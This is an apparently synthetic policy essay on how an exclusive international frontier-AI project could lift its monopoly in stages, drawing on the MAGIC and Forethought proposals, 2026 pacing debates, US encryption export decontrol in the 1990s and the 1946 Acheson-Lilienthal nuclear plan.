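# Staged opening of frontier AI development after an exclusive international phase

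## What an exclusive phase is and what could be opened

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would give one international body the sole right to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. This body would be the exclusive project, and the period in which it held that right would be an exclusive phase. Other developers could still build AI below a limit called the reserved capability line. Proposals tend to define this limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because inspectors can find and count chips and data centres far more easily than ideas.

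Unless governments intend an exclusive phase to be permanent, it has to end somehow. They could pick a date on which everyone may build anything, or they could choose staged opening, which means lifting the exclusivity in steps that each let more parties do more. Nobody has ever run an exclusive AI project, let alone ended one, and the people who design such projects have mostly focused on how to start them. Two of the designs still contain enough detail about what comes afterwards to work from.

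### Two designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the stricter one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) MAGIC would be a single, very secure facility under an international treaty. No one else could lawfully train a model above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs on their territory and would later also track advanced chips. Systems for one domain, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected.

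MAGIC has no end date, and Hausenloy and colleagues foresee its compute threshold moving only downward. As algorithms become more efficient, a given amount of compute yields a more capable model, so the threshold would have to fall to keep reserving the same capabilities for the project. They do propose stages for the project's own work. MAGIC would first build provably safe models that match existing ones in capability, then expand slowly, stopping to wait for new evidence whenever it could not prove safety. In a footnote, they also suggest using two thresholds instead of one. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above the lower threshold, and training above the higher one would be illegal by default. The range between the two would be a sensible place for developers to start when the project lets them back in, although the paper does not propose this.

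*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month that also proposes MAGIC, comes nearer to a condition for opening. Innovation could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it would be safe and beneficial. The paper does not specify which leaders would decide, by what vote or on what test. Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, has since emphasized prohibition instead. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, without waiting for another warning shot.

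The second design, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a time limit. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It contains a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran an early global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. One or more private companies would build the AI under contract.

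From the start, members of this project could train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's figure, but only if the project approved and they accepted oversight to verify that the model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would also need its permission, or they would lose their AI-related trade. The project could move the threshold as it learned more about AI capabilities and as algorithms improved.

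The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI were developed in 2030, for example, the deadline would be 2035. The treaty's definition of AGI is demanding: AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had met that definition. This decision could matter a good deal because it would start the five-year period.

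This deadline only requires the parties to replace one agreement with another, and the new one could keep the monopoly in full. There is also no fallback if the negotiators miss the date. Still, an interim treaty requires its members to negotiate again, which MAGIC never does, and this fits the note's stated aim of avoiding locking in major decisions where possible.

The same note explains why anyone would want the phase to be short. Forethought values at least a temporary monopoly because it gives the developer room to slow down or pause for a few months at critical moments, to favour less dangerous uses of AI, and to guard its models from theft. But the note lists concentration and abuse of power and a loss of innovation as disadvantages compared with regulated private enterprise. These disadvantages last as long as the monopoly does, including after the dangerous period when it brings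 most of its benefits.

### Who would vote to open

Under the draft treaty, most decisions need a simple majority of votes, which are allocated by equity share. Listed major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the main text of the note also requires the consent of at least two-thirds of the founding members. Two of the listed decisions would plainly amount to opening. One is when to release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run and modify the model. The other is whether to transfer intellectual property, with the right to commercialise it, to private companies. The list also includes deployment of a model and any amendment of the treaty.

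The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Their combined 67 per cent is just over two-thirds, so the founders could release a model to the whole world without anyone else's vote. Nothing on the list could pass if the United States voted against it. Under the extra rule in the main text, any four of the nine founders could also block a release.

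The draft's list of major decisions omits arguably the largest one, changing the 10^27 line, which it leaves "up to Intelsat for AGI". The list also omits approving a particular training run above the line. Read literally, the draft makes both ordinary decisions, which the United States could take alone with its 52 per cent, while publishing the weights of one ageing model would take a supermajority. This may well be a slip in a draft that does not claim to be finished. A staged opening would require correcting it, because raising the line is the step that creates new frontier developers.

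### Use, weights, methods and the right to develop

"Opening" can refer to four different things, and a project could grant any of them while it withheld the rest.

| What opens | What outsiders gain | Vote in the Forethought draft | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | They send requests to a model that stays on the project's computers | Two-thirds | Yes, by closing access |
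| Weights | They hold a copy, which they can run and modify | Two-thirds | Hardly, once copies spread |
| Methods | They learn how the project builds its models, or may exploit that knowledge commercially | Two-thirds | A licence can lapse; the knowledge stays |
| Right to develop | They may train their own models above the line | Simple majority, on a literal reading | For future models, if governments can enforce it |

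Letting others use the models is the mildest form of opening, and some of it would happen during the exclusive phase. Countries in good standing with Intelsat for AGI would get cheap, restricted access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software query a model without holding a copy of it. The project could watch for misuse and cut a customer off. It would lose that control if it published the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), or if it gave them to a single company that then suffered a theft. While the weights stay inside the project, Forethought proposes encrypting them, if technically feasible, and giving each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, which might otherwise take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

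Opening one of the four can in effect open another. Suppose the project publishes a training method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. A developer who stays at 10^27 FLOP can now build what would have taken 2 × 10^27 the year before, so the reserved capability line has in effect gone up although nobody voted to raise it. Releasing weights raises a similar problem. Someone who downloads a strong model can train it further with a small fraction of the original compute, and a rule that counts only the new operations would not account for what the resulting model can do.

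The right to develop frontier AI may be of little use on its own. If the project lifts the limit on development but keeps its methods secret, the organisations best placed to benefit are its own contractors and any former frontier companies that have kept their research staff together. Newcomers would have permission but little else to help them. An opening intended to undo a concentration of power would probably have to include both the methods and the right to develop, which is riskier than opening either alone.

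### Possible orders

The most direct way to stage the opening is by capability. The project sets a capability limit, lets everyone build up to it, and raises it in steps. The proposal called Plan A works roughly this way, with a shared ceiling. This approach suits a world in which danger rises with capability and someone can measure capability well. A limit in FLOP is a poor substitute because, as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models.

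Opening by developer assumes that much of the risk depends on who is building. The project would first license developers that had passed checks on their security, safety practices and ownership, and would keep the existing limit for everyone else. Opening by model age means releasing older generations while the newest stay closed. The rationale is that a model that has been in supervised use for years is less likely to do something unexpected, and that defenders have had time to prepare for what it can do. This rationale is weaker if an old model can still do something, such as help with a biological weapon, against which no good defence has appeared.

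A project could also open by domain, starting with narrow AI (systems for one field or task) before general systems. MAGIC's own research would follow that order. This works as long as the narrow systems stay narrow and the domain is not itself dangerous.

The last order, which looks the safest, is to share safety tools first (the methods and software for testing, understanding, securing or monitoring AI) and hold back everything that makes models stronger. The two may be hard to separate, because some safety research could also make models stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of MAGIC trying to reduce its dependence on "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody understands, by finding ways to reach the same capability with a smaller black box. Anyone who applied the technique to the largest existing models could make them significantly more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues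 therefore propose vetting all of MAGIC's research before other researchers see it, including those from signatory countries.

A project need not choose a single order. It could release evaluation software first, then license a few vetted developers to train above the line while releasing old weights to everyone. It would need to check how these steps interact, because a safety tool that is harmless when models are small may not be harmless once licensed developers have large ones.

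### Stages or a single date

The main argument for opening in stages is that some evidence about a model becomes available only after people outside the laboratory use it. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If that is right, no amount of testing inside an exclusive project could settle in advance whether a full opening was safe. A small opening would at least provide information about the next one, and any mistakes would be smaller.

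*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes building this kind of learning into a project under the American government. At each formal checkpoint, the project would need a safety case before it could start the next stage. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leadership to plan for the end state from the beginning. Her checkpoints govern what the project itself may build, but the same test could also be used to decide what others may build.

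Her report also gives a sense of how large a step might be. In 2025 the leading companies' safety frameworks called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for gains such as better algorithms, had grown by a set factor: two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If a limit rose from 10^27 to 10^28 and algorithms stayed the same, a developer scaling up to the new limit would pass three such checks at OpenAI's interval but only one at Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. The companies chose these intervals for their own models, monitored by their own staff. An international body opening development to outsiders might want shorter intervals.

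A single date also invites a rush. Developers would know years ahead when the limit would end, so they would stockpile chips and start their largest training runs as soon as it did. Regulators and network defenders would then face all the new models at about the same time. Someone also has to choose the date without knowing what AI will be like by then. The 2045 date in the Forethought draft, for example, was set in January 2026.

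A fixed date has the advantage of binding the monopolist. With stages, people must decide repeatedly whether to open further, and those people have interests. Members of Intelsat for AGI would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and those profits would shrink as competitors appeared. The contractor that built the models would have a strong incentive to find the latest safety case unconvincing. Excluded companies would push just as hard for opening, and they too would bring experts. Each stage would invite new lobbying, whereas a date fixed in a treaty would give lobbyists only the date to target, and it would be hard to change.

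Long uncertainty also does damage, because a company that cannot tell whether its licence will come in two years or twelve will not keep a frontier research team on the payroll. When the opening arrives, there may be few organisations left to use it, and the project's monopoly would continue after it had legally ended. Each stage of opening puts more trained people, methods and perhaps weights beyond the project's reach, which makes the remaining limit harder to enforce. The kill switches that Forethought wants in the project's data centres would not disable copies of the weights held elsewhere.

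On balance, the case for stages seems stronger, provided that governments can keep each stage from running into the next. If they cannot, they control only the first step, and the later stages are stages in name only. Governments could partly address the worry about endless delay by opening in stages, on evidence, but setting a final date after which exclusivity lapses unless the members vote to renew it. The Forethought deadline goes part of the way, but it does not make exclusivity lapse.

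### Pacing without an exclusive project, December 2026

No exclusive project exists in December 2026, and the United States, whose consent any such project would need, has turned the idea down. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, records that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the United Nations in September, the same week that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Days later, six American companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with the White House. The accord doesn't change anyone's right to develop AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its subject as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

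Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier progress across all developers, has gained support. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

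Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation but maintained that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. One principle, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, is a set of capability thresholds beyond which models could not be trained or deployed without matching gains in safety and security. Another is a waiting period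 before a new frontier model may help improve its successor. The law would set it at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period.

Accounts of the reception differ. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes it as chilly outside Anthropic, while Parekh recalls that the heads of several rival companies endorsed the September essay within hours and that Washington then called it a hoax.

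Unlike an exclusive phase, pacing slows everyone and gives no one a monopoly, but it still needs a rule for moving a limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI does not specify a first threshold, a timetable or an enforcer, and Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

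## Encryption exports: decontrol by key length, customer and product

American export controls on encryption in the 1990s had an exact numerical threshold, an expiry date and an agency to enforce them, unlike the limits that OpenAI proposes. The government still gave up most of the controls within four years.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros (bits), can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department treated nearly all encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally let companies export products with keys of up to 40 bits, with some exceptions for banks and for foreign subsidiaries of American firms. The National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on the licences, wanted to keep being able to read the foreign communications it intercepted.

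Anyone in the United States could use encryption of any strength. But most companies did not want to make a separate, weaker version for export, so the export limit also restricted the strength of the encryption Americans could buy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration intended this, partly because it doubted it could change the domestic rules.

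### What each bit adds

An attacker who lacks the key can try every possible one. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work by 2^16, or 65,536. In January 1997, an attack of this kind found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years.

Specialised hardware changed that. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, unveiled a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and tested 88 billion keys a second. It took 56 hours to find a key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the American government had adopted in 1977. At that rate, trying every key would take:

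| Key length | Keys, relative to 40 bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 65,536 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 16.8 million | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10^26 | 10^20 years |

Six months later, the same machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the internet broke another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

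A limit on key length becomes stricter as computers improve. Even under an unchanged rule, a 40-bit product protected its user less each year, and exporters had more to complain about. A limit on training compute becomes looser over time, so AI officials would increasingly need to lower it, whereas encryption officials faced growing pressure to raise theirs.

### 56 bits, on a condition

The 40-bit limit was weak almost from the start. In 1992, the State Department and a software trade association agreed that programs using two common ciphers could be exported with 40-bit keys. By mid-1995, according to the book chapter *Encryption and U.S. Law*, two independent groups had broken 40-bit keys from the export version of the Netscape browser.

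The administration was willing to allow stronger encryption if the police could still decrypt the data. It first promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys two government agencies would hold, but industry rejected it. The administration then turned to key recovery, in which a trusted third party, or sometimes the user's own organisation, keeps a spare key and gives it to the authorities when they make a lawful request.

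In a White House statement of 1 October 1996, Vice President Al Gore said that companies could export 56-bit encryption products after a one-time review if they submitted a plan for building key recovery into their future products. Their export licences would last six months, and the government would renew them only if the companies met agreed milestones. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. After two years, exporting 56-bit products without key recovery would become illegal again.

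The arrangement had a condition, regular checks and an automatic end, which on paper is about as careful as a staged opening gets. But in September 1998, a few months before the two years ran out, the administration dropped the requirement for key recovery plans and made the permission for 56-bit exports permanent.

Key recovery had failed by then, for reasons the Congressional Research Service sets out. Foreign competitors did not have to offer it, and customers had little reason to buy products whose keys the American government might obtain. A group of cryptographers warned that the spare keys would create a new way to steal data. Key recovery also lacked firm support abroad. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development neither endorsed nor rejected access to keys in its 1997 guidelines, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. The commerce secretary, William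 Daley, conceded in 1998 that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. A government can attach a condition to a stage of opening only if buyers cannot get the same thing elsewhere without that condition.

### Trusted customers first

The administration was also relaxing controls by type of customer. In May 1997 it let companies export encryption of any key length designed for financial transactions, including home-banking software that banks could give to customers worldwide. In July 1998 it announced easier exports to financial institutions in 45 countries. The institutions included the world's 100 largest banks, according to *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a report by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that had taken over licensing of commercial encryption.

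More customers became eligible in September. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) lists those who could now receive encryption of unlimited strength after a one-time review of the product: subsidiaries of American companies almost anywhere, and insurers, health organisations and online merchants in the 45 countries. Makers of drugs and biochemicals did not count as health organisations, and online merchants that sold munitions did not qualify. The White House put the new markets at almost 70 per cent of the world's economy. Everyone else could receive 56-bit encryption, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

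The order of customers makes sense, because banks and insurers need secrecy, keep records and answer to regulators, so the police could often get the information another way. The 56-bit part of the policy is odder, because the government freed DES for general export two months after a small charity had shown that it could break the cipher. Industry groups welcomed the change but immediately said it was not enough. Only selected customers could get encryption strong enough to resist a determined attacker, since someone with a modest budget could now break DES.

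### Wassenaar tightens a limit

In December 1998 the United States took its policy to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated their export controls. The members removed controls on encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. They also closed what American officials considered a loophole by setting a 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption software, which the arrangement had previously let members export with keys of any length.

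Mass-market software with strong encryption thus went from uncontrolled to controlled while controls on almost everything else were being loosened. In the *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, and a sister body said they "deplore" the change. The American government had wanted tighter controls. In a press release translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), the German economics ministry stressed that "certain states" had failed to make relaxation depend on key recovery.

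The new limit had gaps, because it left public-domain software free for export and each member applied the rules through its own licensing system. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*, the members removed the 64-bit limit in December 2000. This was the only time in this sequence that governments restricted exports that had been open, and the restriction lasted two years.

### The rule of 14 January 2000

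In September 1999, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* announced the largest step, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put it into force in January 2000. For most customers, access to a product now depended on the kind of product and whether the buyer was a government, instead of on key length.

| Export | Terms |
|---|---|
| Any key length, to companies, individuals and other non-government customers | No licence after a one-time technical review |
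| Retail products of any key length | No licence for any customer, including foreign governments, after a review had classed the product as retail |
| Mass-market products of up to 64 bits | Free of the special encryption controls after review |
| Public source code with no royalty on products made from it | No review; the exporter sent the bureau a copy or the web address |
| Any product, to foreign subsidiaries of American companies | No review |
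| Non-retail products, to foreign governments | Licence required, with civil uses such as tax or social insurance more likely to get one |
| Anything, to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | No exports under these exceptions |

To count as retail, a product had to be generally available, for example through independent shops or in large volumes online. Its encryption had to be hard for users to change, and the product could not need substantial support or be customised for the buyer. Operating systems qualified, as did free downloads that met the other tests, but high-end routers and other network infrastructure did not.

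If the bureau did not object during its 30-day review of a product, the company could start selling it to non-government customers. A company could also lengthen the keys in a reviewed product if a company officer certified that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Twice a year, exporters reported where certain products with keys longer than 64 bits had gone. They did not have to report free downloads, retail sales to individuals or most banking products.

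The government gave up most of its power to refuse exports, but it still saw most new products before they went on sale and learned who was buying some of them. This combination may be the most useful part of the rule for anyone designing a late stage of AI opening. A project could let outsiders train models above the old limit without asking permission, while still requiring them to register the training run and submit the model for testing.

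The treatment of source code is harder to explain as part of a plan. Users can change source code more easily than any other form of encryption, and products that users could easily change were excluded from the retail category. Yet public source code got the lightest terms of all. Posting it on the internet, where someone in Iran could download it, did not count as knowingly exporting it to Iran. Officials were probably giving up control where they had the least chance of enforcing it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* acknowledged that controls on proprietary encryption were easier to enforce than those on open-source code.

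According to the same report, in the rule's first months, from January to the end of September 2000, the bureau handled 680 requests for review of strong encryption, covering 1,077 items, and classed 65 per cent of the items as retail. Licence applications fell by 37 per cent from the previous fiscal year, to 1,094, of which the bureau denied nine. In fiscal 1998 it had denied only 13 of 1,753. The old controls therefore seem to have limited exports mainly through delay and paperwork, and by leading companies to weaken products or not try to export them. Delays continued after the reform, and the law firm WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* warned clients that a "30-day" review could take two months or more.

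In October 2000, the government dropped most of the distinction between public and private customers in 23 countries (the 15 members of the European Union, plus Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland). Companies could ship to these countries as soon as they had notified the bureau, without waiting 30 days, and could include source code and high-end routers. They needed licences only for "cryptanalytic items", specialised tools outside normal commercial use.

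The administration made this change to keep up with the European Union, which was loosening its own rules. WilmerHale noted that officials had earlier maintained that foreign governments would not drive American policy, but the administration had already promised in the January rule to protect American exporters if the EU loosened its controls.

### What set the pace

Outside pressure set the pace of decontrol. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), Daley explained the January 2000 rule as an adjustment to "marketplace realities". The rule's preamble cites no evidence about what criminals or foreign governments had done with the products freed in 1996 and 1998, though an official who opens in stages should be able to say what the last stage showed.

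A 1997 survey counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 from the United States. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration had disputed the conclusion that exporters drew from such counts, arguing that American encryption was generally better and still dominated the market, and that foreign sellers used the American controls to advertise their own products.

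Both sides had a point, one about whether strong foreign products were available and the other about how widely they were used. A drug cartel or a hostile government needed only one good foreign product, so the control had largely failed against them. The government's supporters conceded that strong products existed but said few people used them. Criminals deal with banks and airlines and use whatever encryption comes with ordinary software. Keeping strong encryption out of that software was still of some use to the NSA, although it also left everyone else with weaker protection.

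The control on finished products could do little once the methods were public, as the case of Network Associates showed. The company could not export Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), its 128-bit encryption program, but a book containing the program's specifications could legally leave the country. In March 1998 Network Associates announced that a Swiss firm had built its own version from the book, without technical help, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name.

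Industry also had support in Congress. More than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition in 1998 to lobby against the controls. A bill to loosen them gained 257 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives in 1999, well over half its members. Five committees produced conflicting versions, two of which would have strengthened the president's powers, and the House never voted on it. But the administration announced its new policy within two months of the last committee reports. Officials presumably preferred writing their own rule to having Congress write one.

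The courts were less consistent. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of a cipher, won rulings that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court ruled in his favour in May 1999. Philip Karn lost his challenge to the export controls on a diskette of source code, even though the same code was already in a printed book, because the law did not let judges review what the president classed as a defence article. An earlier draft of the January 2000 rule lacked the provision that freed open-source code. The Bernstein ruling may have helped to get it added, but companies and privacy groups had also criticised the omission.

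The DES machine publicly showed how much effort it took to break 56-bit encryption. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, officials had claimed until 1998 that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. After that summer, nobody could credibly defend 56 bits as adequate protection.

### Demands for access after the opening

Diffie and Landau (2000) wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that industry treated the 2000 rule as a victory. Privacy groups were less sure, because the whole opening rested on regulations that a later administration could reverse. They wanted Congress to put it into law.

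In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh went further than export control, telling a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into encryption products sold inside the United States. Vice President Gore said that Freeh was giving the FBI's view and that policy had not changed. The House Intelligence Committee amended an encryption bill to include a similar requirement, and the bill then stalled.

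The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the idea its best chance. Two days later Senator Judd Gregg told the Senate that encryption makers had an obligation, "as a matter of citizenship", to help the authorities obtain keys under court supervision (Congressional Record, *H.R. 2500*, 2001). The journalist McCullagh described the speech as a call for a global ban on encryption without back doors, and reported that Gregg later told the Associated Press he was preparing legislation (*Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*, 2001).

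Gregg never introduced the encryption bill, and by mid-October his spokesman was saying that he had "no intention" of working on one. CCIA (2001), a computer industry association that had written to oppose the idea, welcomed the news. In June 2002, nine months after the attacks, the Commerce Department loosened the controls again by extending mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its renamed export bureau. Diffie and Landau titled their paper on the subject *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

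Senator Gregg's retreat shows how hard it was politically to impose a mandate on strong encryption once businesses and their customers depended on it. Even after a mass-casualty attack, he could not turn alarm into a bill within five weeks. Because there was no bill, nobody found out whether a mandate could have worked technically, given the copies and source code already in circulation.

### Weak ciphers in 2015

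The export limits kept causing harm long after the government lifted them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on a cipher that both support. In the 1990s, software makers added deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers to satisfy American rules, and many servers still accepted them in 2015.

In March that year researchers announced the FREAK attack. Someone able to intercept a connection could exploit bugs in common browsers to force it down to export-grade encryption, with a 512-bit RSA key, and then break the key. (This number is not comparable with 56 bits for DES. An attacker can factor an RSA key much faster than by trying every possibility, so such keys have to be far longer.)

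Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the public internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak option, as did 26.3 per cent of all secure web servers and 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domains. About a week later, the share had fallen to 6.5 per cent among trusted servers but was still 8.5 per cent among popular domains. Some websites still accepted the weak option, including those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

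Logjam followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the web's security protocol itself to force connections down to a different 512-bit method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and it affected all modern browsers. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that 8.4 per cent of the top million domains were vulnerable at first, along with 14.8 per cent of mail servers that used a common form of encryption. Because many servers shared the same large prime number, an attacker who had done one long calculation on the most common prime could quickly break connections to 80 per cent of the web servers that allowed the weak method. Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1 per cent of servers still supported the method.

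These percentages measure the share of servers that were open to attack, not the number of victims. Even so, that exposure should count as a harm of the export controls. Fifteen years after companies had stopped needing a weak version for foreigners, it was endangering Americans too. If an exclusive AI project gave outsiders deliberately weakened security software, for example, it would need a plan for removing that software when it lifted the restriction.

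### How good a guide to AI?

The most important difference from an exclusive AI project is that strong encryption already existed abroad. When the United States lifted its limit in 2000, a foreign government that wanted 128-bit encryption could already get it, so the new rule mainly made the technology more convenient and widespread. An exclusive project might hold a capability that nobody else has. Its first release would then matter far more than any single step in the encryption sequence, so the apparent lack of harm after January 2000 is weak evidence that such a release would be safe. Even that lack of harm is uncertain, because outsiders cannot know how many messages the NSA could no longer read.

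The American government never reserved encryption development for itself, so any American could invent and use a cipher of any strength. The stages of decontrol opened the sale of finished products abroad and later the free circulation of code, which is closer to releasing models and weights than to letting new developers train above a capability threshold. Officials could also specify encryption strength by key length in bits. AI has no equivalent unit of capability, so it would be much harder to settle whether a given model was above or below the threshold.

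Foreign competition weakened the American position by making key recovery unsellable, giving lobbyists an argument and pulling the rules towards Europe's. A project with an effective worldwide monopoly would face no such pressure, and might open too slowly as a result. That could change over time if a country outside the treaty, or a member cheating on it, came close to the project's capabilities. Companies inside the treaty would then start arguing, as exporters did in the 1990s, that the limit held back no one but them. The project would have to judge whether the rival system was really comparable. American officials and exporters disagreed for years on that question, even about products that anyone could buy and test.

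## Atoms for Peace: ending the American monopoly on civil nuclear technology

In March 1946, when only the United States could build an atomic bomb, the State Department published a plan to hand the dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international authority. The plan is probably the closest any government has come to proposing an exclusive phase. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and four other consultants wrote it under the title *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants, and Dean Acheson, whose committee had appointed them.

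### Safe and dangerous activities

A nuclear bomb can be made from either uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that a uranium weapon needs, and enrichment raises that share to around 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in a reactor when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. Chemists then extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

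The consultants considered giving the authority a monopoly on everything nuclear but decided that this "would be hard to live under" and might lose the plan its support. They reserved for the authority only what they called dangerous activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved any one of the three problems of making a bomb, or if an operator could make it do so with minor changes to the plant. The three problems were getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and making these into a weapon.

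To count as safe, an activity had to be physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, even with little supervision and whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine easily met this test. Small research reactors met it if they used "denatured" fuel, in which the explosive isotope is mixed with another isotope of the same element that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. The consultants considered power reactors marginal but would allow them if they ran on denatured fuel and contained no uranium or thorium from which to breed more explosive material. They estimated that anyone who diverted fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

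The authority would own the mines, the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors, and would lease nations fuel for safe reactors. This would make policing simpler, because any mine the authority didn't own would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to determine its owners' intent. A limit on training compute has the same appeal. But the safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and the consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor. About half of all nuclear power would therefore have stayed in the monopoly permanently.

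The consultants expected the line to move, writing that "it will not stay fixed". The authority would do its own research on explosives so that it would be the first to know if a new material became usable. The charter envisaged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would need a way to reclassify activities in either direction, but the consultants did not draft one. They left open which decisions individual nations, the Security Council or the authority would make. They also asked how the authority could take back an activity already in national hands if it turned out to be dangerous, but answered only that they believed such difficulties were manageable.

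Within two weeks, twelve scientists and engineers from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, had to correct the idea of denaturing. Their statement, released by the Department of State (1946), explained that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself. Building plants to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had the plants might need only months.

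Denaturing has worked for uranium, which governments still treat as unsuitable for weapons when it is enriched to less than 20 per cent, but not for plutonium. In 1977 the American government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The consultants had warned that this was possible, but by the time the public learned of the test, reactors had spread to dozens of countries.

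Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and it failed for lack of Soviet support. Congress instead created a national monopoly through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and made nearly all technical information about them secret.

### Opening the American monopoly

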